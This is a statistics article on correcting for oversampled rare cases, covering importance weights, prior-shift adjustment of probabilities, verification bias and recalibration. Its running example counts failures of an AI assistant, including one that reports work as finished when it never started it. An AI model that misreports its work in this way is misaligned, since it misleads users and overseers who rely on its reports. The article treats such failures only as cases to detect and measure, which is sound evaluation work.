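# Correcting bias when rare cases are oversampled in training and evaluation data

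## What changes when a dataset holds too many rare cases

Oversampling a kind of case means giving it a larger share of a dataset than it has in the world. Developers of machine-learning systems do this with rare but important events, such as fraudulent payments, uncommon diseases and harmful answers from an AI assistant. They can use the resulting *enriched set* to train a model to recognise the rare event, or to test how a system handles it. But the set overstates how common the event is, which distorts the probabilities a model learns and several of the scores developers use to judge it. The corrections are mostly simple arithmetic, but they all require a record of how the cases were selected.

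### Why developers collect failures on purpose

Suppose an AI assistant has held 1,000,000 conversations, and 1,000 of them were failures, such as reporting that it had finished a task it never started. A developer who draws 2,000 conversations at random should expect two failures, and will find none about one time in seven. Two examples are too few to train a detector on, and they give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

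Solving this with a larger random sample can require a lot of labelling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that estimating a small failure rate p with a standard error of ε takes about p/ε² random samples. For a rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error a tenth of that rate, this means ten million samples. The same relative precision in the running example would take roughly 100,000 labelled conversations, a tenth of all traffic.

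Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned a small language model to write secure code for comparing secret tokens. A sample of 2,000 outputs typically contained no insecure comparisons, which was not enough to estimate the failure rate. The original model's failures were also too rare to show up in a sample of that size, so it took a few hundred thousand outputs to tell whether fine-tuning had helped. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a rare but severe failure can still matter in practice once a model runs at deployment scale.

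Collecting failures deliberately takes less effort than sampling at random, partly because failures tend to cluster. Kim and colleagues generated many variants of a school maths problem about juggling balls and found that about 82% of one model's errors occurred when the problem used the fraction 2/7. A search aimed at inputs like that finds failures far faster than random sampling. Even developers who can sample real traffic will miss failures that are rare enough. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest skewing the sample toward failures and then correcting for the skew.

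### The running example in numbers

So the developer builds an enriched set. It holds all 1,000 failures and 1,000 non-failures drawn at random from the other 999,000 conversations. (The example is generous in assuming that the developer has found every failure.)

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that are failures, which is 0.1% in deployment and 50% in the enriched set. *Odds* are the ratio of failures to non-failures, which is 1:999 in deployment and 1:1 in the enriched set.

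A detector is a program that reads a conversation and either flags it as a failure or lets it pass. Suppose it flags 900 of the 1,000 failures, for a *sensitivity* of 90%, and 1% of non-failures, which is its *false positive rate*. Each rate is calculated within one class, so neither depends on the size of the other class. *Precision*, the share of flagged cases that really are failures, depends heavily on the sizes of both classes because flagged cases come from both.

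| | Deployment | Enriched set |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Non-failures | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 50% |
| Odds of failure | 1 to 999 | 1 to 1 |
| Failures flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Non-failures flagged | 9,990 | 10 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 98.9% |

*Bayes' rule* connects these quantities. It gives the probability that a flagged conversation is a failure, from the sensitivity s, the false positive rate f and the prevalence π:

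P(failure | flag) = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the rule gives a 98.9% probability that a flagged case is a failure when π is 0.5, but only 8.3% when π is 0.001. A flag is 90 times as likely on a failure as on a non-failure, so it multiplies the odds of failure by 90, whatever they were before. The odds become 90 to 1 in the enriched set but only 90 to 999 in deployment, where most flags are therefore false alarms.

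Many detectors output a probability instead of a yes or no, so it matters whether they have good *calibration*, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that if estimates are calibrated, 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have the event or later develop it. Calibration is always relative to a population. For example, a model that couldn't tell conversations apart and gave each a 50% chance of failure would be right on average in the enriched set, but its estimates would be 500 times too high in deployment.

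### Weighting the sample back to deployment

Anyone who knows how common each kind of case is in both places can recover deployment averages from the enriched set. Write p(x) for the frequency of a kind of case x in deployment, q(x) for its frequency in the sample, and g(x) for whatever is to be averaged. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

average of g in deployment = Σ p(x) g(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · g(x) = average of w(x) g(x) in the sample,

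where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the *importance weight*. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace a large family of machine-learning methods back to this identity.

In the example, each failure has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each non-failure has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If we divide by the total weight at the end, only the ratio between these weights matters, so we can multiply both by 500 to get simpler weights of 1 and 999. Each failure in the set then represents only itself, while each non-failure represents 999 conversations like it.

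The weighted failure rate is 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000 × 999), or 0.1%, and the weighted precision is 900 / (900 + 10 × 999), or 8.3%. Both match the deployment figures.

The identity holds only if every kind of case that contributes to the average had some chance of entering the sample, because weighting cannot account for a kind of conversation that the developer never collected. Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. If the random draw had contained 13 flagged non-failures instead of 10, the estimated precision would have dropped from 8.3% to 6.5%.

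### What enrichment distorts, and what it can leave alone

A classifier trained on balanced data gives probabilities for the rare class that are too high, because it learns a higher share of rare cases than the population has. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) explains this problem in its review of SMOTE, a popular balancing method that creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. The problem is easy to miss, and none of the 71 empirical studies in the review's corpus reported a measure of calibration.

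In the running example, a model trained on the enriched set gives some conversations a 50% chance of failure. If the model is calibrated on that set, half of those conversations are failures. In deployment, conversations with the same score include 999 non-failures for every failure, so their true failure rate is one in 1,000. Rescaling the odds corrects the estimate when enrichment has changed only the shares of the two classes, as it has here.

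The decision threshold moves along with the probabilities. To flag whatever is more likely than not to be a failure, this model needs a cut-off of 99.9% on its own scale, not 50%. *Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip* describes the same mismatch in a screening tool for a heart disease. The study used a cut-off of 0.5 on the training data, and the reported accuracy figures imply that slightly more than half of those data were cases. On a second dataset, where 1% were cases, the study calibrated the model and used a cut-off of 0.06. Sensitivity and the false positive rate barely changed, but precision fell from 96.8% to 24.0%.

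Enrichment also distorts estimates of a system's performance on a test set. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a breast cancer risk model and a Dutch population study that recorded every participant's outcome. The full cohort had 1.69 times as many cancers as the model predicted. In enriched subsets containing the women who developed cancer and a sample of those who did not, the unweighted ratio was 18.38. Weighting each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection brought the ratio to 1.68, which corrected the distortion from sampling without hiding the model's real error.

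Developers of language models often cannot do the same, because they pick hard cases by judgement and so have no selection probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built around conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations on "challenging prompts" separately from those on "representative prompts".

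Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked whether such tests correctly show if a new model is better or worse than the last. They looked at types of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Results on the challenging prompts gave the correct direction of change in 7 of 13 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Regenerating answers to a uniform sample of past traffic gave the correct direction in 12 of 13. Thirteen comparisons is a small sample, but the wide gap suggests that hand-picked failures can mislead about whether a behavior is becoming more common, as well as about how common it is.

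A model can rank cases just as well when its dataset holds too many rare ones. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. Each axis is a proportion within one class, as *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* explains, so the balance between the classes does not affect the AUC. Rescaling the model's probabilities afterwards also preserves the order of the cases. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a study of classifiers built from decision trees, the AUC was 0.863 before and after such a rescaling.

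This holds only if the sampled non-failures resemble the rest. In the breast cancer data they did not, because women who stayed in the study longer had more chances of being selected as cancer-free controls. The unweighted ranking score was 0.61, compared with 0.65 in the full cohort, and weighting brought it back to 0.65. A model can also rank cases well without producing usable probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues cite two heart-disease models with nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a risk threshold of 20%, the first would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the second, which overestimated risk, would have selected 206.

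### Correcting the sample is different from caring more about failures

It can be reasonable to let a detector flag too much, because missing a failure may be far worse than raising a false alarm. That judgement is about how much harm each error does, so it would apply equally to a representative dataset.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that, if correct decisions cost nothing, the best policy is to flag a case whenever its probability of failure is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. Elkan also proved that changing the class balance can have the same effect as moving the threshold. Multiplying the number of common cases in the training data by t/(1 − t) makes a learner with a 50% threshold act as though its threshold were t.

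Applied in reverse to the developer's example, the theorem implies that keeping one non-failure in 999 and using a 50% threshold is equivalent to training on the original data and using a 0.1% threshold. This treats a missed failure as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio came from the decision to collect equal numbers of failures and non-failures, not from anyone weighing the harms.

The two adjustments have opposite effects and are best kept separate. Correcting for the sampling gives each non-failure a weight of 999, while treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm gives each failure a weight of 99. A developer who wants both adjustments can apply both weights, or can first estimate probabilities corrected for the sampling and then account for the greater harm of misses when choosing the threshold. Elkan recommended training on the dataset as given and making decisions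 from the estimated probabilities, at least for the Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time.

More recent evidence from neural networks supports this. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, once with an ordinary loss and once with a loss that weighted pneumonia 99 to 1. They judged both versions by the weighted loss, after adjusting the ordinary version's predictions for the weights. The ordinary version scored better at every stage of training and in every run, even though the other version had been trained to minimise that loss. They argue that heavy weighting pushes nearly all predictions toward "pneumonia", after which the loss hardly improves when the network gets better at telling doubtful images apart. They found the same pattern in a second task, classifying everyday images. Two tasks are too few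 to establish a general rule, but they undermine the assumption that the training loss should reflect how serious each kind of error is.

Controlled training experiments like this one show how weights affect a particular kind of model. Theory establishes which corrections are exact under which assumptions about how the cases were chosen. Researchers have applied those assumptions to real populations for decades in observational studies, especially case-control studies in epidemiology. Simulations let researchers compare a corrected estimate with a true value they set in advance. Measurements of live systems are the hardest test because the true failure rate is unknown and the labels may be wrong.

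## Theory: how the cases were selected decides which correction is valid

The *prior-shift adjustment* rescales the odds from the sample's prevalence to the deployment prevalence. It gave correct probabilities in the running example because the developer had chosen conversations by their label alone. If the developer had chosen them by topic, or by what a detector flagged, the same adjustment could have made correct probabilities wrong.

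*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) gives a way to distinguish these situations. Each conversation has a *selection indicator* s, which is 1 if the conversation entered the set and 0 otherwise. It also has features x, which a model can see, and a label y, which is failure or non-failure. The right correction depends on whether the chance of selection, P(s = 1 | x, y), varies with x, with y or with both.

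Bayes' rule gives the effect of selection on the odds. Among conversations with the same x,

odds of failure in the set = odds of failure in deployment × r(x),

where r(x) = P(s = 1 | x, failure) / P(s = 1 | x, non-failure).

r(x) is how many times more likely a failure was to enter the set than a non-failure with the same model inputs. Dividing a model's predicted odds of failure by r(x) corrects them, provided r(x) is known.

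| Selection depends on | What stays fixed | Valid correction | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | P(x given y), and so sensitivity and the false positive rate | Prior-shift adjustment for probabilities; one weight per class for averages | Choosing cases within a class by anything else; adding synthetic cases |
| Recorded features | P(y given x), the risk for given features | None for probabilities, if the model can represent the true risks; weights of 1/P(s = 1 given x) for averages | A cause of selection that the model cannot see; kinds of case with no chance of selection |
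| A detector's flag | The failure rate among flagged cases and among unflagged cases, and so precision | As for recorded features, with the flag or its score as one of them | Labelling only flagged cases; discarding the score |
| User reports or a developer's judgement | Nothing for certain | Bounds, or a random sample of the cases left out | Guessing the chance of selection wrongly |

### Selection by label

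In the enriched set of 2,000 conversations, each failure had a selection probability of 1 and each non-failure a probability of 1 in 999, whatever the conversation was about. So r(x) is 999 for every conversation, and a single rescaling corrects every prediction. The sampled failures and non-failures are still representative of their classes, and only their proportions have changed. Amos Storkey called this prior probability shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, 2009). Many later papers call it label shift.

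This pattern is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the failures came from a year of traffic and the non-failures from last week. A conversation about a spring event could then enter the set only if it was a failure, and r(x) would no longer be the same for every topic. Synthetic failures cause a similar problem, since they may not look like real ones.

*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) describes two conditions that a pure change in prevalence must meet, both useful as checks. The AUC must be the same in the set and in deployment, and the distribution of deployment inputs must match that of the set's failures and non-failures mixed at the deployment prevalence.

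The blend condition can be checked without new labels. If a model is calibrated on the enriched set, a developer can adjust its predictions to the deployment prevalence, run it on unlabelled traffic and see whether the adjusted predictions average to that prevalence. In an example where Tasche deliberately violated the condition, an adjustment aimed at a prevalence of 5% produced an average of 6%. A mismatch is evidence against selection purely by label, although a match would not prove such selection.

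### Selection by recorded features

Now suppose that 50,000 of the million conversations are long tasks in which the assistant uses tools, and that these conversations contain 800 of the 1,000 failures. The developer keeps all of them, plus a random tenth of the other 950,000 conversations, which should add about 20 failures. The set has about 820 failures in 145,000 conversations, a prevalence of 0.57%.

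The failure rate in the set is more than five times the deployment prevalence, but the model's probabilities need no adjustment. Long tasks fail 1.6% of the time and other conversations 0.021% of the time, both in the set and in deployment. The developer selected conversations only by kind, so failures and non-failures of the same kind were equally likely to be included, and r(x) is 1. Adjusting the predictions to an average of 0.1% would lower the estimate for long tasks from a correct 1.6% to 0.29%.

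All of this holds only if, as Zadrozny requires, the model's inputs include every variable that affected selection, even one with no direct bearing on the outcome. A model whose inputs did not distinguish long tasks from other conversations would give every conversation the set's average risk, 0.57%. In Zadrozny's example, a model of a treatment's side effects needs to include whatever doctors considered when deciding whom to treat.

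The other requirement is that P(s = 1 | x) be above zero for every x. If the developer had kept only long tasks, the set would contain no information about failures in the other 950,000 conversations. A model would still produce a number for them, but only by extrapolating from long tasks.

Some models become less accurate even when both requirements are met. Zadrozny trained several kinds of classifier on a standard benchmark dataset, after making people under 30 nine times as likely as others to be selected. For logistic regression, the gap in error rate between biased and unbiased samples shrank as the samples grew. For naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, the error rate rose as the biased sample grew. Decision trees did well, although her theory had suggested they would be sensitive to the bias.

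Much of this depends on whether the model is *well-specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true risks. A misspecified model will have errors somewhere, and they will tend to be where the training set has few cases. Without weights, such a model fits the training distribution, and *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that the result can differ drastically from the best model for deployment.

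*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that when the model is well specified, ordinary unweighted fitting finds the best predictor for deployment and needs less data than weighted fitting. (*Covariate shift* usually means a change in the inputs that leaves the risk for each input unchanged.) The same paper proves that weighting is the best possible strategy against certain worst-case forms of misspecification. Weighting can therefore protect against having the wrong model, but it makes the estimates noisier. Kimura and Hino describe a compromise that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimates steadier but leaves some bias.

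Averages, however, need weights no matter how good the model is. The raw failure rate in the developer's set is 0.57%. Counting each ordinary conversation ten times gives (800 + 200) / (50,000 + 950,000), which is the correct 0.1%. A model's average error on a test set needs weights too, and Zadrozny argues that this makes correcting for selection more important in evaluation than in training. She demonstrated the correction on records of charity donations, giving richer donors a 90% chance of selection and poorer ones 30%. The average donation in 1,000 such samples was consistently too high. With weights, the estimates centred on the true average of 15.62, though they varied slightly more.

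A developer who no longer knows the selection probabilities can sometimes recover them. Zadrozny trains a second classifier to predict s from x, using examples from the whole population. These examples don't need labels for y, so ordinary unlabelled traffic is enough, as long as selection depended only on x.

### Selection by a detector's flag

Developers often find failures by running a detector over their traffic and labelling what it flags. The detector computes its flag from the conversation, so this is selection by features and the same two requirements apply. The new model must receive the flag, the score behind it or the inputs that produced it, and unflagged conversations must have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

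The detector from the running example flags 10,890 of the million conversations, and 900 of those flagged are failures. Suppose the developer labels all the flagged conversations and nothing else. The failure rate in the labelled set is 8.3%, which is also the true failure rate for flagged conversations in deployment. A model that learned only this average would correctly give each flagged conversation a risk of 8.3%.

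But the developer may notice that failures are 83 times as common in this set as in deployment, mistake it for a label-enriched set, and adjust the predictions to the deployment failure rate of 0.1%. The adjustment divides the odds of failure by 90, which cancels the 90-fold increase in odds associated with a flag. Each flagged conversation then gets a risk of 0.1%, so the predictions imply about 11 failures across all 10,890 conversations, when there are 900.

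The adjusted probability of 0.1% could still be correct for a conversation whose flag status is unknown. This would be the case if the detector had read tool logs unavailable to the new model and, within each class, its flags were independent of the visible text. For any given text, a failure would then have had a 90% chance of selection and a non-failure a 1% chance, so r(x) would equal 90 everywhere, as in selection by label.

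Real detectors probably catch some kinds of failure more easily than others, so r(x) would vary with the text and no single factor would correct for it. The simplest protection is to store the detector's score with every labelled conversation and give that score to the model.

But the score does not help with the other 989,110 conversations. They contain 100 failures, or about one in 9,900, and a developer who labels only flagged cases cannot learn this.

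### Verification bias

Labelling only what a detector flags also inflates its apparent sensitivity and false positive rate. The detector flagged all 900 known failures, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 90%. It also flagged every known non-failure, so its false positive rate appears to be 100% too.

Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. It arises because doctors are more likely to order a costly or invasive definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose screening test was positive. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

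Checking a few of the negatives reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative), used on 1,000 people, a tenth of whom have the disease. If doctors verify everyone who tests positive and a tenth of those who test negative, sensitivity among the verified patients is 98% and specificity is 47%.

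The Begg–Greenes correction calculates the failure rate separately for flagged and unflagged cases, applies each rate to its whole group and recomputes the scores. Suppose the developer labels all the flagged conversations and a random 1% of the unflagged ones (about 9,900). The unflagged sample should contain one failure, which represents 100 in the full unflagged group. The uncorrected sensitivity would be 900/901, or 99.9%, and the corrected sensitivity would be 900/1,000, or 90%.

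That is the expected result, but an actual sample could easily give a different one. More than one time in three, the sample would contain no failures and the estimate would be 100%. With two failures, it would be 82%. A known, nonzero chance of selection is enough to remove the bias, but the estimate can still be imprecise.

The correction can be very large. Alonzo applied it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound stress test for heart disease. Doctors checked the diagnosis in 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. Correction lowered sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0% and raised specificity from 65.0% to 94.4%. The change was smaller in *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, where the sensitivity of a test for hidden blood fell from 81.4% to 68.1% when judged against examination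 of the upper digestive tract. Correction can also change estimates of prevalence. *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy* found this spinal cord disease in 36.1% of scanned patients, but the corrected estimate for all patients was 20.1%.

Unlike these studies, *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients whose disease status was set by the researchers, so the true answer was known. The researchers checked every patient that an algorithm flagged and a random sample of the rest. Averaged over 162 scenarios, ignoring the sampling overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points and understated specificity by 38.1. Accounting for it left an error of about half a point in sensitivity and almost none in specificity.

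They then repeated the exercise on real breast cancer patients, whose charts they had reviewed in full. The algorithm's true sensitivity for recurrence within three years was 63.0%. Corrected estimates from random samples of 125 unflagged charts averaged 65.5%, close to the true value, but the middle 95% of them ran from 45% to 87%, so any single estimate could be far off.

This design does not distort precision, which depends only on flagged cases, because the developer has labelled all of them. Selection by label has the opposite effect, preserving sensitivity and distorting precision. But de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues warn in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that precision is safe only if the decision to verify depended on the test result alone. Doctors also consider a patient's history when deciding whom to verify, and someone reviewing flagged conversations may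 well start with the most alarming ones, which would make precision among the reviewed cases too high.

### Why a known failure rate is not enough

A developer who doesn't know how cases entered a dataset may still know the deployment prevalence. Adjusting the predictions so that their average matches that prevalence doesn't ensure that the individual predictions are accurate, because many different sets of predictions have the same average.

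For example, suppose a model gives a high score to 10% of conversations and a low score to the rest. An overall prevalence of 0.1% is equally consistent with failure rates of 0.55% for high scores and 0.05% for low ones, with 0.91% and 0.01%, or with 0.1% for both. Among 100,000 high-scoring conversations, there would be 550, 910 or 100 failures, respectively.

Tasche studied this problem in credit risk, where banks estimate each borrower's chance of default from past data and then rescale the estimates to match an expected overall default rate. He built an example in which 1% of past cases and 5% of new cases were positive, and compared eight methods of recalibration. Seven produced an average estimate of about 5%. But the implied AUCs, which measure how well the scores separate risky cases from safe ones, ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

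Each method relies on an assumption about how the old and new data differ, and knowing the target prevalence is not enough to tell which assumption is true. Tasche suggests also requiring the AUC to stay at its original value, which narrowed the differences between methods but did not eliminate them. He deliberately made the old and new data very different, so the methods may disagree less in ordinary use. Holding the AUC constant is also an assumption, and it would be false if the developer had picked unusually difficult non-failures.

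### User reports and other unknown selection

Many collections of failures come from users who reported a bad answer. A user has to notice the problem and care enough to report it, so the chance of selection depends on the label, the topic and the user, and nobody has recorded it. Zadrozny writes that when selection depends on both x and y, one cannot hope to learn the right relationship from the selected cases unless additional recorded variables account for the selection.

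It may still be possible to bound the answer. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) studies a similar problem in professional basketball. The NBA publishes reviews of refereeing in the final minutes of close games. These cover every foul the referees called, but only the non-calls that reviewers considered important. In 223 games, the reviews listed 591 correctly called fouls and 170 missed ones, so referees appear to have caught 77.7% of the 761 fouls.

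The figure of 77.7% is an upper limit on the share of fouls the referees caught, because any missed fouls that the reviewers left out would lower it. If the reviews listed 60% of the missed fouls, the true share is 67.6%, and if they listed 30%, it is 51.1%. The lower limit is 2.4%, which assumes that every uncalled contact between players was a foul and is too low to be useful.

The same reasoning applies to the running example. Suppose the developer has confirmed the 900 flagged failures, and users report 20 more that the detector missed. The detector's sensitivity is then at most 900/920, or 97.8%. If users report only one in five missed failures, the detector missed 100 and its sensitivity is 90%. If they report one in twenty, it missed 400 and its sensitivity is 69%.

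Comparing the detector's miss rates on two versions of the assistant can be more robust to under-reporting than estimating either rate alone. Suppose users of a second version report 40 missed failures, again alongside 900 that the detector caught. The detector appears to miss more on this version, and a low reporting rate cannot explain the difference if it is equally low for both. For reporting alone to explain it, the second version's users would have to be twice as likely as the first version's to report a missed failure. Guan and Zhou calculate tipping points of this kind so readers can judge whether such a large difference in reporting is plausible.

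Metrics computed within a selected set need more caution. In one of Guan and Zhou's simulations, reviewers listed every missed foul but chose the non-fouls by how important they looked. On the listed plays, a score that carried no information about fouls had an AUC of 0.17 instead of the expected 0.5. A developer who fills a test set with non-failures that resemble failures could make a detector look much worse at ranking than it is.

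It is hard to tell from the selected data alone whether selection depended on the label. De Groot and colleagues say that the assumption of no such dependence cannot be tested with the data at hand, because the information needed is missing. Alonzo describes a statistical test that includes disease status in a model of who was verified, but its result depends on having chosen the right form for that model. Even a weak dependence on the label can matter. When Tang and colleagues made the odds of review 1.2 times as high for patients with the disease as for otherwise similar patients without it, their estimates of sensitivity became biased and their confidence intervals missed the true value more often.

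The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of the conversations that nobody reported. Every conversation then has a known chance of selection, and whether a user reported it becomes another recorded feature. If users had reported 300 of the 1,000 failures, a random 10,000 of the remaining conversations would contain about seven more failures. Seven would be enough to show that many failures go unreported, but too few to estimate precisely how many.

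## Theory: adjusting predicted probabilities to the real failure rate

If a developer chose conversations by label alone and knows the prevalence in deployment, one multiplication converts a model's predictions for the enriched set into predictions for deployment. The converted predictions are only as good as the original ones. Many neural networks give scores so extreme that the multiplication barely changes them, so correcting their predictions also requires labelled data.

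### Deriving the adjustment

For a conversation with features x, Bayes' rule gives

odds of failure given x = [P(x given failure) / P(x given non-failure)] × prior odds.

The *prior odds* are the odds of failure before anyone looks at the conversation: 1 to 1 in the enriched set and 1 to 999 in deployment. The ratio in brackets compares how often failures and non-failures have these features. Selection by label leaves it unchanged, so it cancels when we write the equation once for each setting and divide:

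deployment odds = sample odds × (deployment prior odds / sample prior odds).

In the running example, the multiplier is 1/999. Suppose a model trained on the enriched set gives a conversation a 0.90 probability of failure, which is odds of 9. Dividing by 999 gives odds of 0.009, or a probability of 0.9%. The conversation is nearly nine times as likely to be a failure as the average one, but it is still almost certainly not a failure.

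| Score on the enriched set | Sample odds | Deployment odds | Deployment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.099 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 10 | 90.9% |

Elkan proved an equivalent formula for probabilities. If p is correct where the prevalence is b, the correct probability where the prevalence is b′ is

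p′ = b′(1 − b)p / [b′(1 − b)p + b(1 − b′)(1 − p)].

Elkan suggested that someone who does not yet know the prevalence can train on a balanced set and put in b′ later.

Multiplying the probability itself by the ratio of the two prevalences, 0.1%/50% or 0.002, gives the wrong answer. It would turn 0.90 into 0.18%, a fifth of the correct figure, and no conversation could ever receive more than 0.2%. Tasche notes that banks adjusting their estimates upward this way can get default probabilities above 1, which cannot happen with the odds formula.

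### Moving the threshold instead

The adjustment keeps the conversations in the same order, so every threshold on the deployment scale has an exact equivalent on the original scale. A deployment threshold of t corresponds to sample odds of 999 × t/(1 − t). For t = 50%, the equivalent sample probability is 99.9%, the cut-off from the first section. For t = 1%, the threshold from the earlier example of unequal costs, it is about 91%.

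A developer who only needs to flag conversations can therefore move the threshold and leave the scores alone. Adjusting the scores as well would correct for the oversampling twice. The developer still needs adjusted probabilities to calculate the expected number of failures, or when a missed failure does more harm in some conversations than in others.

Either way, the scores need to be stored with enough decimal places. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) reports that Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for options its user defines, rounds them to two decimals. If the developer's model did the same, every score above 0.995 would become 1.00. After adjustment, those scores should range from about 17% to nearly 100%, but rounding would have made them identical.

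### Several kinds of failure, and sampling rates instead of prevalence

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the form for any number of classes:

deployment probability of class i = wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for class i, and wᵢ is that class's importance weight (its deployment prevalence divided by its sample prevalence).

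Suppose 600 of the 1,000 failures are false reports of finished work and 400 are harmful answers, and the developer trains on 400 conversations of each kind plus 400 non-failures. The weights are 0.0018 for false reports, 0.0012 for harmful answers and 2.997 for non-failures. A prediction of 60% false report, 30% harmful answer and 10% non-failure becomes 0.36%, 0.12% and 99.5%. The adjustment can also change which kind of failure looks likelier. If the model predicted 45% for a false report and 50% for a harmful answer, the false report would be likelier after the adjustment, because the training set underrepresents false reports relative to harmful answers.

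Another version suits developers who know how they sampled but not how common failures are. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, consider *undersampling*, which keeps every rare case and keeps each common case with probability β. A case whose true probability is p then has this probability in the reduced set:

pₛ = p / [p + β(1 − p)].

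Solving for p gives

p = βpₛ / (1 − pₛ + βpₛ).

With β = 1/999, a score of 0.90 again becomes 0.9%. The formula does not use the prevalence, but it holds only if the developer kept all the failures and the original pool resembles deployment traffic.

### When the assumed prevalence is wrong

Suppose the developer's search missed half the failures, and the million conversations really contained 2,000. The deployment prevalence is then 0.2%, and the right divisor is 499 instead of 999. Dividing by 999 makes the odds of every adjusted prediction about half as large as they should be. A score of 0.90 should mean 1.8% instead of 0.9%, a score of 0.999 should mean 67% instead of 50%, and a score of 0.9999 should mean 95% instead of 91%. An error in the prevalence therefore changes small probabilities by almost the same factor, and it causes the largest errors in percentage points near the middle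 of the scale.

Sampling error alone can produce mistakes of this size. If the developer finds ten failures in 10,000 random conversations, a 95% confidence interval for the prevalence runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Across that interval, the corrected probability of failure ranges from 0.4% to 1.6% for a score of 0.90, and from 32% to 65% for a score of 0.999.

A single number can correct a wrong prevalence, but not the distortion from synthetic failures. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, the formula barely changed the calibration error of models trained with SMOTE's artificial cases.

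### Why accurate scores matter most near the top of the scale

The formula also assumes that the model is calibrated on the enriched distribution. Rough calibration can be enough for moderate shifts. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it where one class made up 10% of cases. Adjusting its probabilities with the true prevalences raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%, although those probabilities were only approximate.

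That shift divides the odds by 9. Dividing them by 999 makes small differences near the top of the scale matter far more, since scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 mean deployment probabilities of 50% and 91%. The enriched set provides little evidence for distinguishing those two scores. Even if all 1,000 of its failures scored 0.999, a calibrated model would give that score to only about one of its non-failures. If they all scored 0.9999, the expected number would be 0.1. Checking this part of the scale takes many more labelled non-failures, ideally ones the model did not see in training. Adding them changes the prior odds of the calibration set, so the divisor has to change too.

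### Networks with extreme scores

Training a network until its loss is close to zero makes this problem much worse. The usual loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. This loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.010 when p is 0.99 and 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss on all of them by making every score more extreme. More extreme scores would increase the loss only on misclassified examples, and none remain, so the scores can move toward 0 and 1 even for kinds of conversation that the network often gets wrong on new data.

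Dividing the odds by 999 subtracts 6.9 from the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a network gives a group of new conversations log-odds of 20, but only 95% of conversations with that score in a held-out part of the enriched set are failures. The correct sample odds are 19 to 1, so the correct deployment probability is 19/(19 + 999), or 1.9%. The formula instead lowers the log-odds from 20 to 13.1, which is a probability of 99.9998%.

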